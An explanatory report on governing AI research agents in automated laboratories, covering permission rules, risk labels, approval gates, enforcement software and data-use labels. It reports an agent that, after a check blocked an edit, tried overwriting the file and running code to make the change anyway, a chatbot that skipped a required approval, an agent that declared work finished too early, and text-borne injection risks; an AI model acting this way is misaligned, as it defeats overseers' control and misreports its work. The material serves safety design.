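# Governing AI research agents: permissions, risk labels and policy limits in automated science

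## Research agents and the rules that research already follows

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a study by choosing and using tools, with limited human direction. Most are built around a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, connected to programs, databases and in some cases laboratory machines. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) excludes models that a person prompts at every step, because the person is then selecting the next action. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a planner that breaks a question into tasks, a memory for earlier results, a set of tools, and a verifier that checks the results and has the planner try again if something is wrong. A tool call is a request from the agent to a program, database or instrument.

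Committees already review studies on people and work with dangerous organisms, data owners set conditions on who may analyse what, and institutions approve staff and rooms for particular kinds of work. Most of these rules were developed for people who describe a project, submit it and wait for an answer. There is no settled view on how they should apply to software that plans and acts continuously, and the proposals differ mainly in where they would place the limit.

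### One study from question to paper

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary example from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where an automated system studied how nutrients change the resistance of baker's yeast to chemical stress.

The system started with about 60,000 facts about yeast genes, traits and metabolism from public databases. A pattern-finding program extracted 735 logical rules from them, and a regression linked those rules to measured amino-acid levels, which gave 1,933 hypotheses. One was that yeast cells with less arginine, an amino acid, tolerate caffeine better.

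A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, planned the experiments. One agent wrote several experimental plans for a hypothesis, and a second picked the best based on relevance, safety and fit with the laboratory's constraints. A person then reviewed the chosen plan for safety, as the laboratory's regulations required. A third agent then turned the plan into a structured file, which software compared with the original hypothesis. If the file failed this check, the agent tried again, up to three times.

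Machines did most of the bench work. Software laid out the plate, a robot pipetted the ingredients, and the yeast grew for 20 hours. A mass spectrometer (an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass) then analyzed 976 injections, 336 of them quality controls. People prepared stock solutions, carried the occasional plate and moved files between computers that had no network connection.

Statistical code then analysed the growth curves. As the system had predicted, arginine made caffeine more harmful. The system had also predicted that arginine would rescue yeast under lithium stress, but it had little effect. Results from an earlier experiment led to a follow-up, which showed that the compound aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. The system stored its prompts, plans and results in a database. The researchers put the data in public repositories and wrote the paper themselves,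 with AI help on grammar and clarity. In the university's own account, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), senior author Ross King leaves research priorities and ethical oversight to human scientists.

Nothing in this study was secret or especially dangerous. The same steps would be subject to consent rules and data agreements if they used patient records instead of yeast databases, and to biosafety review if they used a pathogen instead of yeast.

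### Permissions, risk labels and policy constraints

A permission is a rule stating which actions an agent may take, on what, for whom and within what limits. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a self-driving laboratory in Toronto, where software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. The agent decided which of 28 small reaction mixtures to measure next in a search for the best way to make a dye. Before it could start, a researcher approved the campaign limits: the goal, the measurement method, the injection volume, the wells it could sample and the number of injections. The agent needed no further sign-off within those limits.

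A risk label assigns a task, material, dataset or tool to a category that determines which safeguards apply. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, propose one for Google's automated laboratory. Software that tracks what goes into each container would flag a protocol for making new DNA or RNA. The flag would send the protocol to a screening service without itself forbidding the work.

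A policy constraint is a rule from law, a funder or an institution, put in a form that people or software can apply to a workflow. For example, the safety regulation at Chalmers requires a person to assess each plan before it goes to the robots. This also creates an approval gate, a point where work stops until a named person agrees.

All three need an enforcement point, a place in the workflow where a person or program checks a request and can refuse it. The yeast study has several, and the right-hand column below lists rules that a laboratory could apply at each one. The yeast team needed few of these rules.

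| Stage | What happened in the yeast study | What could attach there |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | The system loaded public databases | A policy constraint on purpose, carried by a data-use label (a machine-readable statement of the purposes for which a dataset may be used) |
| Planning | Agents drafted and chose a plan; a person read it | A risk label on the organism or compounds, which decides who must approve |
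| Writing the protocol file | Software compared the file with the hypothesis | A permission listing allowed compounds and volumes |
| Running instruments | Robots pipetted and grew the yeast; the spectrometer measured it | A permission covering method, samples and number of runs |
| Analysing results | Code processed growth and metabolite data | A permission on where code may run and what it may send out |
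| Releasing results | Researchers deposited data and published | A policy constraint on sensitive findings |

### Approved projects and separate tool calls

Existing research rules apply to units larger than a single tool call. Ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, review research on people and approve it one project at a time. A licence names a person or a site, a data agreement covers a dataset, and other controls apply to a material wherever it goes.

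In the Toronto experiment, the agent made 465 tool calls in its main workspace under one approval of the campaign limits and one switch that enabled it to act. The researcher sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes, while the agent submitted 13 wells for measurement and analysed 16 results. The ethics statement in the yeast paper covers the whole project in one sentence, which correctly states that the work needed no approval from a human-subject or animal welfare committee.

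Doctoral students already take hundreds of unreviewed steps inside an approved project, and no committee wants to hear about each one. But a student knows roughly what the approval covers, can notice when a new idea falls outside it, and has to answer for the result. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, notes that traditional laboratory safety assumes that a person is present at critical moments and able to judge and intervene. When an agent makes those decisions, designers have to write that person's know-how into the system.

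A tool call contains little information about the study it belongs to. A request to inject well E4 with a given method does not show what the project is for, what the people behind the data consented to, or whether the plan has changed since someone approved it. The same request can therefore be routine in one study and a breach in another. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that in chemistry the same tool may need different permissions in different settings. It says an agent's risk depends on its authority, whether its actions can be undone, which substances and equipment it can access, and the consequences of a mistake.

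An approved limit can also be changed later, outside the software's approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record. This did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 injections. Liu and colleagues rightly report this as a limitation of their design, because the checks enforced whatever number was in the record, whether or not it had gone through the approval step. In a study on people, a change like this to an approved protocol would normally go back to the reviewers.

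### Safe execution and hazardous experiments

Operational safety means protection against accidents and faulty execution. Judging whether the experiment itself is hazardous or open to misuse is a separate task. That judgment matters most for dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results or methods could also be used to cause serious harm.

In Toronto the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests. Some would have queued the same well twice or repeated an identical call. Others came when another session held the instrument, when the queue was full, or before the researcher had enabled the agent. Liu and colleagues call their checks "operational rather than chemical" and suggest adding a hazard assessment before anyone approves the campaign limits.

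Google's system, VERID, checks physical details more closely. It keeps a digital model of the robot, the plates and the liquid in every well, and each block of commands must first run successfully in simulation. In one test the simulator stopped the agent from lowering eight pipetting channels, at least 72.0 millimetres across, into a trough 71.2 millimetres long. The design also includes rules against mixing reagents that could react dangerously. These checks guard against accidents, but a protocol for assembling a dangerous gene could pass them all, because the volumes fit, nothing collides and the reagents are compatible. Delley and colleagues therefore treat biosecurity as a separate layer, and the DNA and RNA screening described above is an extension still to be built. Their published tests used only food dye and water.

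Conversely, a screening service can clear a harmless DNA sequence but cannot detect whether the robot arm is about to hit the plate reader.

Neither kind of check establishes that the science is sound. In the first VERID test, the agent had to dilute dyes by half at each step. Its commands passed the simulation and the robot carried them out, but most of the dyes were diluted by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 because the pipette tips were working at the bottom of the wells. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes more generally that instrument success and scientific validity need different evaluators. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* likewise concludes for data analysis that correct code execution does not show that the study design was appropriate. A laboratory's report that its agent "passed all safety checks" therefore gives outsiders little information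 unless it specifies the checks.

### What research agents can do in late 2026

Agents have gone furthest in research that needs only a computer. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that drafts a task, generates ideas, runs experiments in an isolated computing environment, analyses the results and writes the report. The system worked on machine-learning problems without human help and produced an optimisation method that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven unseen control tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tests agents on 100 tasks taken from frontier research. The agents carry out each task, from planning to a final self-review, without human intervention.

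Physical work is more uneven, partly because the phrase "AI scientist" covers systems that do quite different things. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) separates proposing an experiment, executing it and confirming the result. CRISPR-GPT designs gene edits but does not carry them out. Google's Co-Scientist proposed drug candidates for a form of leukaemia, and human specialists chose which to test and guided the cell experiments. ChemAgents physically carried out six multistep chemistry tasks, and a seventh in a new laboratory. The distinction matters for governance because a system that only proposes experiments cannot directly cause a laboratory accident, though its proposals may still be dangerous if someone else uses them.

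The Toronto agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, falls in between. People prepared every reaction, and the agent chose the measurements and interpreted them. When the team replayed the stored data, the agent typically reached the best condition at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. Google also has a closed-loop system for protein design. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a run in which the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but added controls showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules for the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review sequences, check protocols and supervise the robot.

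Connecting an agent to equipment is getting easier. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduces a shared specification that lets agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. According to Anthropic, it cuts integration work from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The standard is in a limited preview. If it spreads, integration work will no longer limit how many laboratories agents can work in.

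King argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that machines can already automate the individual components of science and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. The human steps in the yeast study therefore look temporary. The study used a language model from August 2024, far behind current ones. Brunnsåker and colleagues expect that other agents could eventually take over the safety review too, though they describe this as an area of active development. Outsiders often cannot reconstruct what an agent did. Of 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, code was released for 83%, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were released for only 38%.

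### Where the limits could sit

One view is that limits belong in laboratory software, so that a tool call outside the agent's permissions fails before it reaches an instrument. Another is that they should be attached to protected data, through data-use labels and secure research environments, where approved users analyse sensitive data on controlled computing systems and only checked results can leave. Supporters of risk labels would sort work by hazard and reserve heavy safeguards for the tasks that need them. Others would have ethics boards, and the biosafety committees that review work with biological hazards, judge the project as a whole before it begins. Under vetted access, the supplier provides a tool, dataset, material or service only to users whose identity and purpose have passed a check. The remaining view is to keep audit records, which are lasting logs of what an agent did,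 on whose authority and with what result, and to hold someone responsible afterwards.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions. Does a hazard always show in a single step, or can it arise from a sequence of actions that each look harmless alone (a combined-step hazard)? Can the people at approval gates keep up with an agent that works through the night? How much legitimate research would the limits delay or block?

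## Permissions enforced by laboratory software

When laboratory software enforces the limit, the agent proposes an action, and a separate program that the agent cannot alter allows or refuses it. If that program works, it prevents mistakes in the agent's reasoning from breaking instruments.

### Why separate software should decide

A language model is poorly suited to enforcing limits on its own actions. It can answer the same request differently on two occasions, so a record of good decisions does not guarantee that the next one will be good. It also receives instructions and data through the same channel, so stray text in the error messages, instrument logs or colleagues' notes that a laboratory agent reads can change what it does next. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, designed their safeguards for an agent that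 is not malicious but may issue an unsafe command because of a reasoning error or misleading text.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) argues that a scientist's login often gives access to more than the scientist would ever use, and that the scientist's own judgement limits what they do with it. An agent working under the same login gets that access without the scientist's judgement. Training and prompting can improve the agent's behaviour, but the paper argues that the guarantee that it stays within limits should not depend on them.

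Software that enforces permissions is also much easier to inspect than a model. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, note that enforcement code makes up a small part of an agent system, so verifying it gives engineers a lot of assurance for their effort. A laboratory can also replace the model without rewriting the checks. The Toronto interface, for example, has a menu for choosing the model, and the checks are outside the model.

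A good gate can give the agent more freedom. In earlier quantum experiments, agents chose from libraries of routines that people had written. Wang and colleagues let their agent write control programs from scratch, because the gate checks what a program would do to the hardware, regardless of how the agent wrote it. A laboratory that relied on the agent's judgment instead would have reason to restrict the agent much more.

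The weakness of this approach is that software can only enforce rules written in a form it can test, which is easy for "no more than 20 injections" but hard for "a sensible experiment".

### A permission as a rule

A laboratory permission can be written as a rule with six parts. A request names a user *u*, an action *a*, an object *o* and a method *m*, and it has a cost *c*. The permission lists the allowed users *U*, actions *A*, objects *O* and methods *M*. It also sets a budget *B* and the instrument states *S* in which the action may run. If the campaign has already spent *n* and the instrument is in state *s*, the software allows the request only when:

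*u* ∈ *U*, *a* ∈ *A*, *o* ∈ *O*, *m* ∈ *M*, *n* + *c* ≤ *B*, and *s* ∈ *S*

If any of the six conditions fails, the software refuses the request or holds it until a person decides. The lists of users, actions, objects and methods normally stay fixed during a campaign. The amount spent and the state of the instrument change from minute to minute, so the software must check them just before the action.

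*Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a study of teams of agents, also ties a permission to the version of the policy in force and to a destination, which matters when an action sends data. It records what an agent proposed separately from what the system carried out, so that a reviewer can tell whether the agent avoided a prohibited action itself or the system blocked it.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates authority from context, which is information that may inform a decision but grants no permission. For example, an agent might find a note in the project record saying that the supervisor would be happy with ten more injections. The note is a good reason for the agent to ask for a larger budget, but *B* stays the same until someone with authority changes it.

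### Where the rules come from

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems proposed between 2024 and 2026 for general-purpose agents that handle things like email and files. None of the systems was built for a laboratory, but they examined three questions that a laboratory also has to answer: how a person specifies a permission, how the system derives a working rule from it, and how the system enforces that rule.

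On specification, six systems accept plain language and five offer a fixed menu, such as "always", "once" or "never". Three use security labels that mark data as private or public. Two accept structured rules, and one lets users write any code they like. Five give the user no way to state a permission at all. (One system offers both plain language and a menu, so it counts twice.)

Plain-language instructions must then be translated into rules. In four systems a language model compiles the user's words into a rule, and in seven a model predicts the rule from the task or its context. Two systems translate with ordinary code, and nine apply the user's choice exactly as given. Some systems use more than one approach.

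Of the 21 systems, 12 enforce permissions deterministically, so the same request under the same rule always gets the same answer. Most of the others use a language model to judge each action or write the checking code. Eleven systems base their rules on formal methods, but none comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Being unable to change permissions during a session would be a serious fault in a laboratory, where a campaign can run overnight and the plan often changes after the first results.

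*MetaPermit* (2026) observes that fixed rules cope badly with open-ended tasks, while a model that writes rules on the spot may produce different ones for nearly identical tasks. *FAVA* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a language model turns the task into a structured list of permissions, ordinary code turns the list into a graph, and a solver (a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together) makes the decision. The solver always reaches the same decision from the same list, but the model may still produce different lists for the same task. If the model misreads the task, the solver will enforce the wrong permission. Showing the finished rule to a person before it takes effect is an easy safeguard, at least when the rule is short enough to read.

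Rules can also be layered. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, the owner of a data source sets the maximum permission, and each agent's policy can only narrow it. This arrangement also suits shared instruments. A facility could list the methods that are safe for its equipment, and each project could choose from that list.

Users also need to know whether a rule or a model is making the decision. Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, and it created one without asking. In the logged request, a field marked approval as not required. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. They attribute it to a language model sometimes reviewing the actions itself. A laboratory that bought a product with such a setting could easily believe it had an approval gate when it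 did not.

### The Toronto campaign step by step

The Toronto plate held 28 wells: six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. The agent had to measure them with a liquid chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies its components. The agent had no direct control of this instrument.

The researcher first registered the plate, because the software runs only registered wells. The agent then drafted the campaign limits from the researcher's request. An approval card displayed the limits, and nothing in the campaign could start until the researcher clicked "Approve". A separate switch, "Agent execution", let the agent act. The researcher could turn it off at any time, and the agent could then take no further action that would change anything. Liu and colleagues gave the agent no way to approve its own campaign, enter other people's projects,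 delete records or edit the log of its tool calls.

Each request to measure a well then went through four stages:

1. On the laboratory server, the agent's own process checked the details of the request, the emergency stop, the execution switch, the campaign limits and the method.
2. The records system confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to a project open to the researcher, then created a measurement record.
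3. A service on the instrument's computer claimed the instrument. It compared the method with its own approved list and checked that the queue had room and the instrument was ready.
4. Right after submission, the software polled the instrument's status to catch a run that had failed to start.

If a check failed, the software returned an error message with the reason. The agent was instructed to use refusals to correct its actions, and it generally did. When the software refused an injection because the execution switch was off, the agent posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher to review.

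The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls (2.6%). Nine were stopped at the first stage and three at the instrument's computer. Most of the 12 were duplicates: three identical calls in a row, three requests for a well already in the queue, and two attempts to start a campaign that already existed.

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, so the checks refused nothing for at least the last seven and a half hours of the agent's long stretch without a message from the researcher. The agent never submitted an unapproved method or went over the injection budget. This reflects well on the agent, but it also means the campaign barely tested the limits that matter most.

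The trace below applies the six-part rule to eight invented requests, using limits based on the Toronto campaign. The user is the researcher who owns the project, and the only allowed action is to submit one injection. The objects are the 28 registered wells, the method is the approved one, and the budget is 20. To meet the state requirement, the switch must be on, the instrument must be free, the queue must have room, and the well must not already be waiting. Each accepted request adds one to the count.

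| Request | Injections already counted | Decision | Did the Toronto software log such a case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject well E4 with the switch off | 0 | Refused: state | Yes, once |
| Inject E4 with the switch on | 0 | Accepted | Yes, routinely |
| Inject E4 again while it is in the queue | 1 | Refused: state | Yes, three times |
| Inject B2 while another session holds the instrument | 1 | Refused: state | Yes, twice |
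| Inject B2 with a different method | 1 | Refused: method | No |
| Inject a well that nobody registered | 1 | Refused: object | No |
| Inject F2 after 20 accepted injections | 20 | Refused: budget | No |
| Repeat the F2 request after someone edits the budget to 30 | 20 | Accepted | The edit happened, but the campaign stopped at 20 |

### What the Toronto checks missed

The last row of the trace, where a direct edit to the campaign record raised the budget, is the most worrying. The researcher wanted the larger budget, so no one lost control, but the same edit would have worked if it had been a mistake or had been made by someone without the right to make it.

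This kind of mismatch between approvals and actions is common. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three products in use. In 12, an action went beyond the scope of its approval although nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a tighter policy. The paper proposes checking, at the moment an action takes effect, that the approval is still in force, that the facts behind it are still true, and that the action matches what the person approved.

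In Toronto, a check of this kind could have compared the campaign record with the version on the approval card before each injection. It would have found 30 where the researcher had approved 20, and paused the work until the researcher approved the new number with one more click.

A budget also covers only what the software counts towards it. The campaign used 20 injections, but the instrument ran 32 in the whole study. Eleven of the others were single injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and one was a blank run while the team developed the method. None of these was improper, but a limit meant to save a scarce sample or keep an instrument from wearing out needs to count every injection, however it was started.

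The size of the budget also affected how quickly the agent found the best condition. When Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data with a budget of 28, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best condition only at its 21st injection, compared with about the seventh under tighter budgets. They ran the larger budget only once, so the result may not hold up. If it does, researchers should consider the experiment as well as the risk when setting a budget.

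Nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary "Stop" button during the campaign, so neither has been tested in physical operation. The emergency stop is designed to block new submissions and freeze the campaign, but not to interrupt an injection already under way. Waiting for the injection to finish is reasonable here because the separation method takes seven minutes and uses a tiny volume, but the same design would be unsuitable for an overheating reactor. The team also did not test a campaign in which an agreed warning sign pauses the work until a person decides how to proceed.

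Because it did not check for chemical hazards, the software also treated every registered well alike, whether it held water or a strong oxidant. This mattered less in Toronto because chemists had reviewed the design and people prepared every reaction by hand. The team's next step is to let the agent choose which reaction a person or automated system prepares. The permission will then cover new chemistry, so a list of allowed wells will not be enough.

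### Checking physical limits before a run

*Safe-SDL* proposes rules about the physical state of the laboratory, in addition to lists and counts. It describes the state as a set of numbers, *x*, including temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of materials. Each operating limit is a function of *x* that must stay at or below zero. For a reactor that must not exceed 100°C, the function would be the temperature minus 100.

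When an agent submits a request, the system locks the equipment involved and records its current state. It then simulates the whole path from that state to the target, because a reaction can start and end at safe temperatures and still overheat in between. If any point on the path breaks a limit, the system aborts. Otherwise it runs the action, monitors the sensors and confirms the result before releasing the equipment.

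A second mechanism, called a control barrier function, works during the run. It uses a safety margin *h*, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In its simplest form, the rule is that the margin may shrink no faster than a constant *γ* times the margin that remains:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

For the reactor with a 100°C limit and *γ* set at 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 2 degrees a minute at 80°C, where the margin is 20 degrees, and by at most half a degree a minute at 95°C. The allowed rate falls as the reactor nears its limit. If the agent's command would exceed that rate, the controller replaces it with the closest command that would not.

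That replacement improves safety but can cause problems for the science, because a reaction that the controller has slowed down is a different experiment from the one the agent planned. Researchers therefore need a record of both commands, or they may attribute the result to the wrong conditions.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates the approach with a chemical synthesis. An AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300°C, more than the reactor can handle, and the system rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the system accepts.

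*Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but provides no measurements from it. Its broader argument relies on existing systems and on benchmarks in which language models miss laboratory hazards, and it leaves deployment results to future versions. The mathematical guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the reaction. The paper acknowledges that new reactions may need more cautious limits until someone has characterised them. This is a significant restriction because the research is often meant to explore new reactions.

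Delley and colleagues put part of the idea into practice in their VERID system, whose machine-checked limits draw on *Safe-SDL*. When the simulator rejected an eight-channel move into a short trough, the agent changed its plan to seven channels in the same turn. This is good evidence for the geometric checks, but the tests used dye and water, so they provide no evidence for the rules on incompatible chemicals.

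### A gate for code the agent writes

Wang and colleagues tested a stricter gate on a Duke University experiment that holds charged atoms and molecules in electric fields and controls the atoms with lasers. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes programs that set laser frequencies, voltages and pulse timings, and a wrong value can damage the equipment.

Every tool call needs a token, a digital pass that matches the exact contents of the call. The gate issues most tokens automatically. It first scans the agent's program for forbidden commands. It then runs the program in a simulator, which replaces the devices with software models and lists every operation the program would carry out. Finally, it compares each operation with the limits the operator has set for each device. If everything is within limits, the gate issues a token that works only once.

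Some actions, such as switching off the field that holds the ions, need a token from a person. Switching off that field would lose all the ions and force the team to reload the trap. Using instruments that the simulator does not cover also requires a human token. A person can make these tokens valid for several uses or revoke them later. The team kept the most hazardous equipment away from the agent. The gate rejects any program that operates the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the oven that supplies the atoms has no connection to the agent.

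The agent used this system on real ions at Duke to build a five-stage calibration, with some advice from the operator on data quality and speed. The team then tested the gate on a second system at the University of Maryland, using live control hardware but no trapped ions. All 631 ordinary calibration programs passed. If future programs resemble those, the true rate of false refusals is probably below about 0.5%. The gate also stopped every intended action above a set limit in deliberate attempts to get round it, but its code scan and simulator still had gaps, and a separate software route bypasses review.

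The low refusal rate does not apply to every experiment a physicist might want to run. Some experiments choose the next laser pulse from a measurement made moments before. The result is not available during simulation, so the simulator sets the detector's photon count to zero and follows only that path. Checking every path soon becomes impractical, because 20 measurements with two possible outcomes each would give more than a million paths. The gate therefore rejects programs in which it detects branching on a measurement. The calibrations did not need such branches, but an agent doing real-time error correction would.

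Stored approvals create another problem. To save time, the gate stores its approval of each program that passes and does not simulate an identical one again. If the operator later tightens a limit, the old approval stays valid until someone clears it by hand. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* describes the same fault in commercial products. Wang and colleagues accept it because repeating every simulation after every adjustment would slow routine tuning too much. That may be reasonable in a small team where the same person changes the limits and clears the approvals, but it looks riskier in a shared facility.

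How the gate treats equipment missing from the operator's list is less clear. According to the design description, the gate blocks any unlisted device and refers the request to a person. According to the test summary, channels outside the list are out of scope and pass. Any laboratory adopting the gate should find out which applies to its setup, since a default refusal would help when someone forgets to list a piece of equipment.

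The gate also does not assess whether an experiment makes sense, so a program can stay within every limit and still produce meaningless data. Wang and colleagues left this task out of the gate on purpose, so that its guarantee would stay narrow enough to check. They rely on the agent to notice the problem from its results, but in one part of their study it repeatedly declared too early that it had finished, and people had to redirect it.

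### Leaving protection to lower layers

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs experiments at a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The platform's AI agent gets its permissions from the login of the person using it. A staff login lets the agent move devices and abort experiments, but an ordinary user's login does not. The agent must also get the operator's approval before moving a motor further than a set distance or taking a step such as aborting and resetting an experiment.

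Pandolfi and colleagues state that none of this protects equipment or people. That protection comes from the motor controllers, which have their own limits and physical stops, and from independent safety systems that control radiation and access to the experimental enclosures. These systems block dangerous commands whether they come from an agent, a person or another program. Lightfall's permissions are meant to reduce ordinary mistakes and show afterwards who did what.

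This arrangement is sound for a synchrotron, which needs those protections for its human users anyway. A fault in new agent software cannot open a radiation enclosure. Many smaller laboratories have no such protections beneath the agent software. If they copied only the login checks and confirmation prompts, they would have only the part of the design that its makers do not rely on for safety. The lower layers also do not check the purpose of an experiment, so they would allow a harmful one that stayed within the machine's limits.

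The evidence so far comes from one beamline, where the platform has been in testing since early 2026. In May, the agent set up and started an automated scan on the real equipment from a single request. The team also watched staff make roughly 10 to 20 requests for changes to the control screens. A developer was present to step in, and the results are informal observations.

One of these sessions showed a weakness in permissions that refer to equipment by name. A scientist asked for a control panel with several motors, and the agent matched the scientist's names to devices in the facility's list. It flagged one uncertain match but connected another name to the wrong motor without warning. The scientist noticed and corrected the mistake. If the panel had gone into use uncorrected, a rule allowing movement of that motor would have approved the command, since both the user and the device were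 on the list.

Later in the same session, the agent tried to rename a label and a check blocked the edit. It then tried to make the change by overwriting the file with a different tool, and then by running code directly. The software blocked both attempts, and the agent stopped to ask the user what to do. The stakes were trivial, but the incident is a good argument for enforcing a permission on every route to an action, because a check on the editing tool alone would not have stopped the agent's second attempt. Pandolfi and colleagues are now testing how the agent behaves around large motor moves and destructive commands. They do not yet have a tested policy for when it may act unattended.

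## Conditions attached to protected data

The checks in Toronto and at Duke each protect one instrument in one laboratory, but the same dataset can be used in thousands of places. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers. When it suspended its research platform in April 2026, it emailed 28,582 researchers, according to its Oversight Committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026). No data holder could inspect the agent software each researcher might use.

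Supporters of attaching conditions to data want the data holder to state once which uses are allowed. Every system that stores the data would then apply those conditions, whichever agent or laboratory requests access. This also suits the volunteers, who agreed to certain uses of their data and have no say in which software a laboratory buys.

However, someone who already has a copy of a file can ignore the conditions on its label, so the approach depends on the computers that store the data to enforce them.

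### From a consent form to a label

A data access committee decides, on behalf of a dataset's holder, who may use the data. Traditionally, its members read the consent form and judge whether a proposed study fits. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues (2021) found in *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* that committees can interpret the same words differently. For example, some took a ban on "commercial use" to exclude companies, while others took it to exclude commercial purposes, whoever pursued them.

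The Data Use Ontology replaces such wording with a fixed vocabulary. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that sets standards for sharing genetic data, approved it in 2019. By June 2021 it had 25 terms of two kinds. Permission terms specify the kind of research allowed: general research, health research, research on a named disease, or research on ancestry. Modifier terms narrow the permission, for example to not-for-profit use. Other examples in *Getting your DUCs in a row* include a requirement to collaborate and a limit to genetic studies.

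Labelling works best when a research team puts the standard terms into the consent form before anyone signs it. For older datasets, someone has to translate the original wording into those terms, and different people may translate it differently. In tests of DUOS, a matching system from the Broad Institute, the standard vocabulary covered about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets examined.

More than 200,000 datasets had labels by February 2021, but that figure overstates how far the standard had spread. One Japanese biobank network accounted for 203,900 of them because it counts each sample as a dataset. The six other organisations with completed labels had 2,544 between them.

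### One match that passes and one that fails

Software can match requests to labels because the terms form a hierarchy. Research on a disease is a kind of health research, which is a kind of general research. If *P* is the research a dataset permits and *r* is the purpose of a request, the request passes only when:

*r* ⊆ *P*, and the request meets every modifier

Suppose a dataset's label allows health research, with the modifier "not-for-profit use only". A university team with no commercial aim wants to use the data to look for inherited risks of melanoma, a skin cancer. Its request passes because it meets both conditions. A company that wants the same data to develop a melanoma test for sale is also doing health research, but its request fails because the use is for profit.

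A university study paid for by that company is harder to classify. The label includes no rule on whether sponsored research counts as not-for-profit, so a person still has to decide.

Labels are especially useful to an agent that combines many datasets. If it joins a dataset limited to melanoma research with one limited to not-for-profit use, it may use the result only for not-for-profit melanoma research. Software can work out the combined limits for 40 datasets much faster than a person can by reading the consent forms.

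However, the matching that Lawson and colleagues describe happens when a researcher asks for access. An agent that finds nothing on melanoma might start studying the volunteers' ancestry, which the health-research label does not cover. To catch this, the system would have to make the agent state a purpose for each new analysis, then repeat the match itself.

### The researcher passport

Unlike a label, which describes the data, a digital passport describes the person who wants to use them. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) defines a passport as a set of signed electronic statements called visas. The five types of visa record a data access committee's approval, the terms a researcher has accepted, their status as a researcher, their role at an institution, and which accounts belong to them.

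When a committee approves a researcher's request, it adds an entry to a repository. The next time the researcher signs in, an issuing service turns the entry into a visa, with a digital signature that lets other systems detect tampering. A broker collects the researcher's visas into a passport, which the system holding the data checks before giving access. Every visa has an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it earlier, for instance if the researcher changes institution.

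All five visa types describe a person. If an agent works under a researcher's login, the system receives the researcher's passport and may not detect that the request came from an agent. Another visa type that names the agent and the person responsible for it would let a data holder admit researchers without admitting their agents.

The Global Alliance also planned to put data-use terms into visas, so that one approval would give access to every matching dataset, including new ones. This would mostly save paperwork for a person, but an agent could open and combine all of those datasets in an afternoon, so a committee would be approving far more than it does now.

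### The Five Safes when the user is an agent

Approved users often have to work in a secure research environment. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) describes these environments as the default for sensitive data such as health records, with internet access heavily restricted. Many British data holders run them under the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics first developed, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework*, a guide from one such environment, lists them as safe data, safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs.

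Safe data means that the records carry a low risk of identifying anyone. For example, UK LLC keeps names and dates of birth out of its environment. An agent could weaken this protection because it can quickly compare records with outside information. Blocking its internet access helps, but a language model has already learned much public information in training. UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which someone identified a participant without that person's cooperation. Its Oversight Committee still wants new research on the risk of identification, taking future AI models into account.

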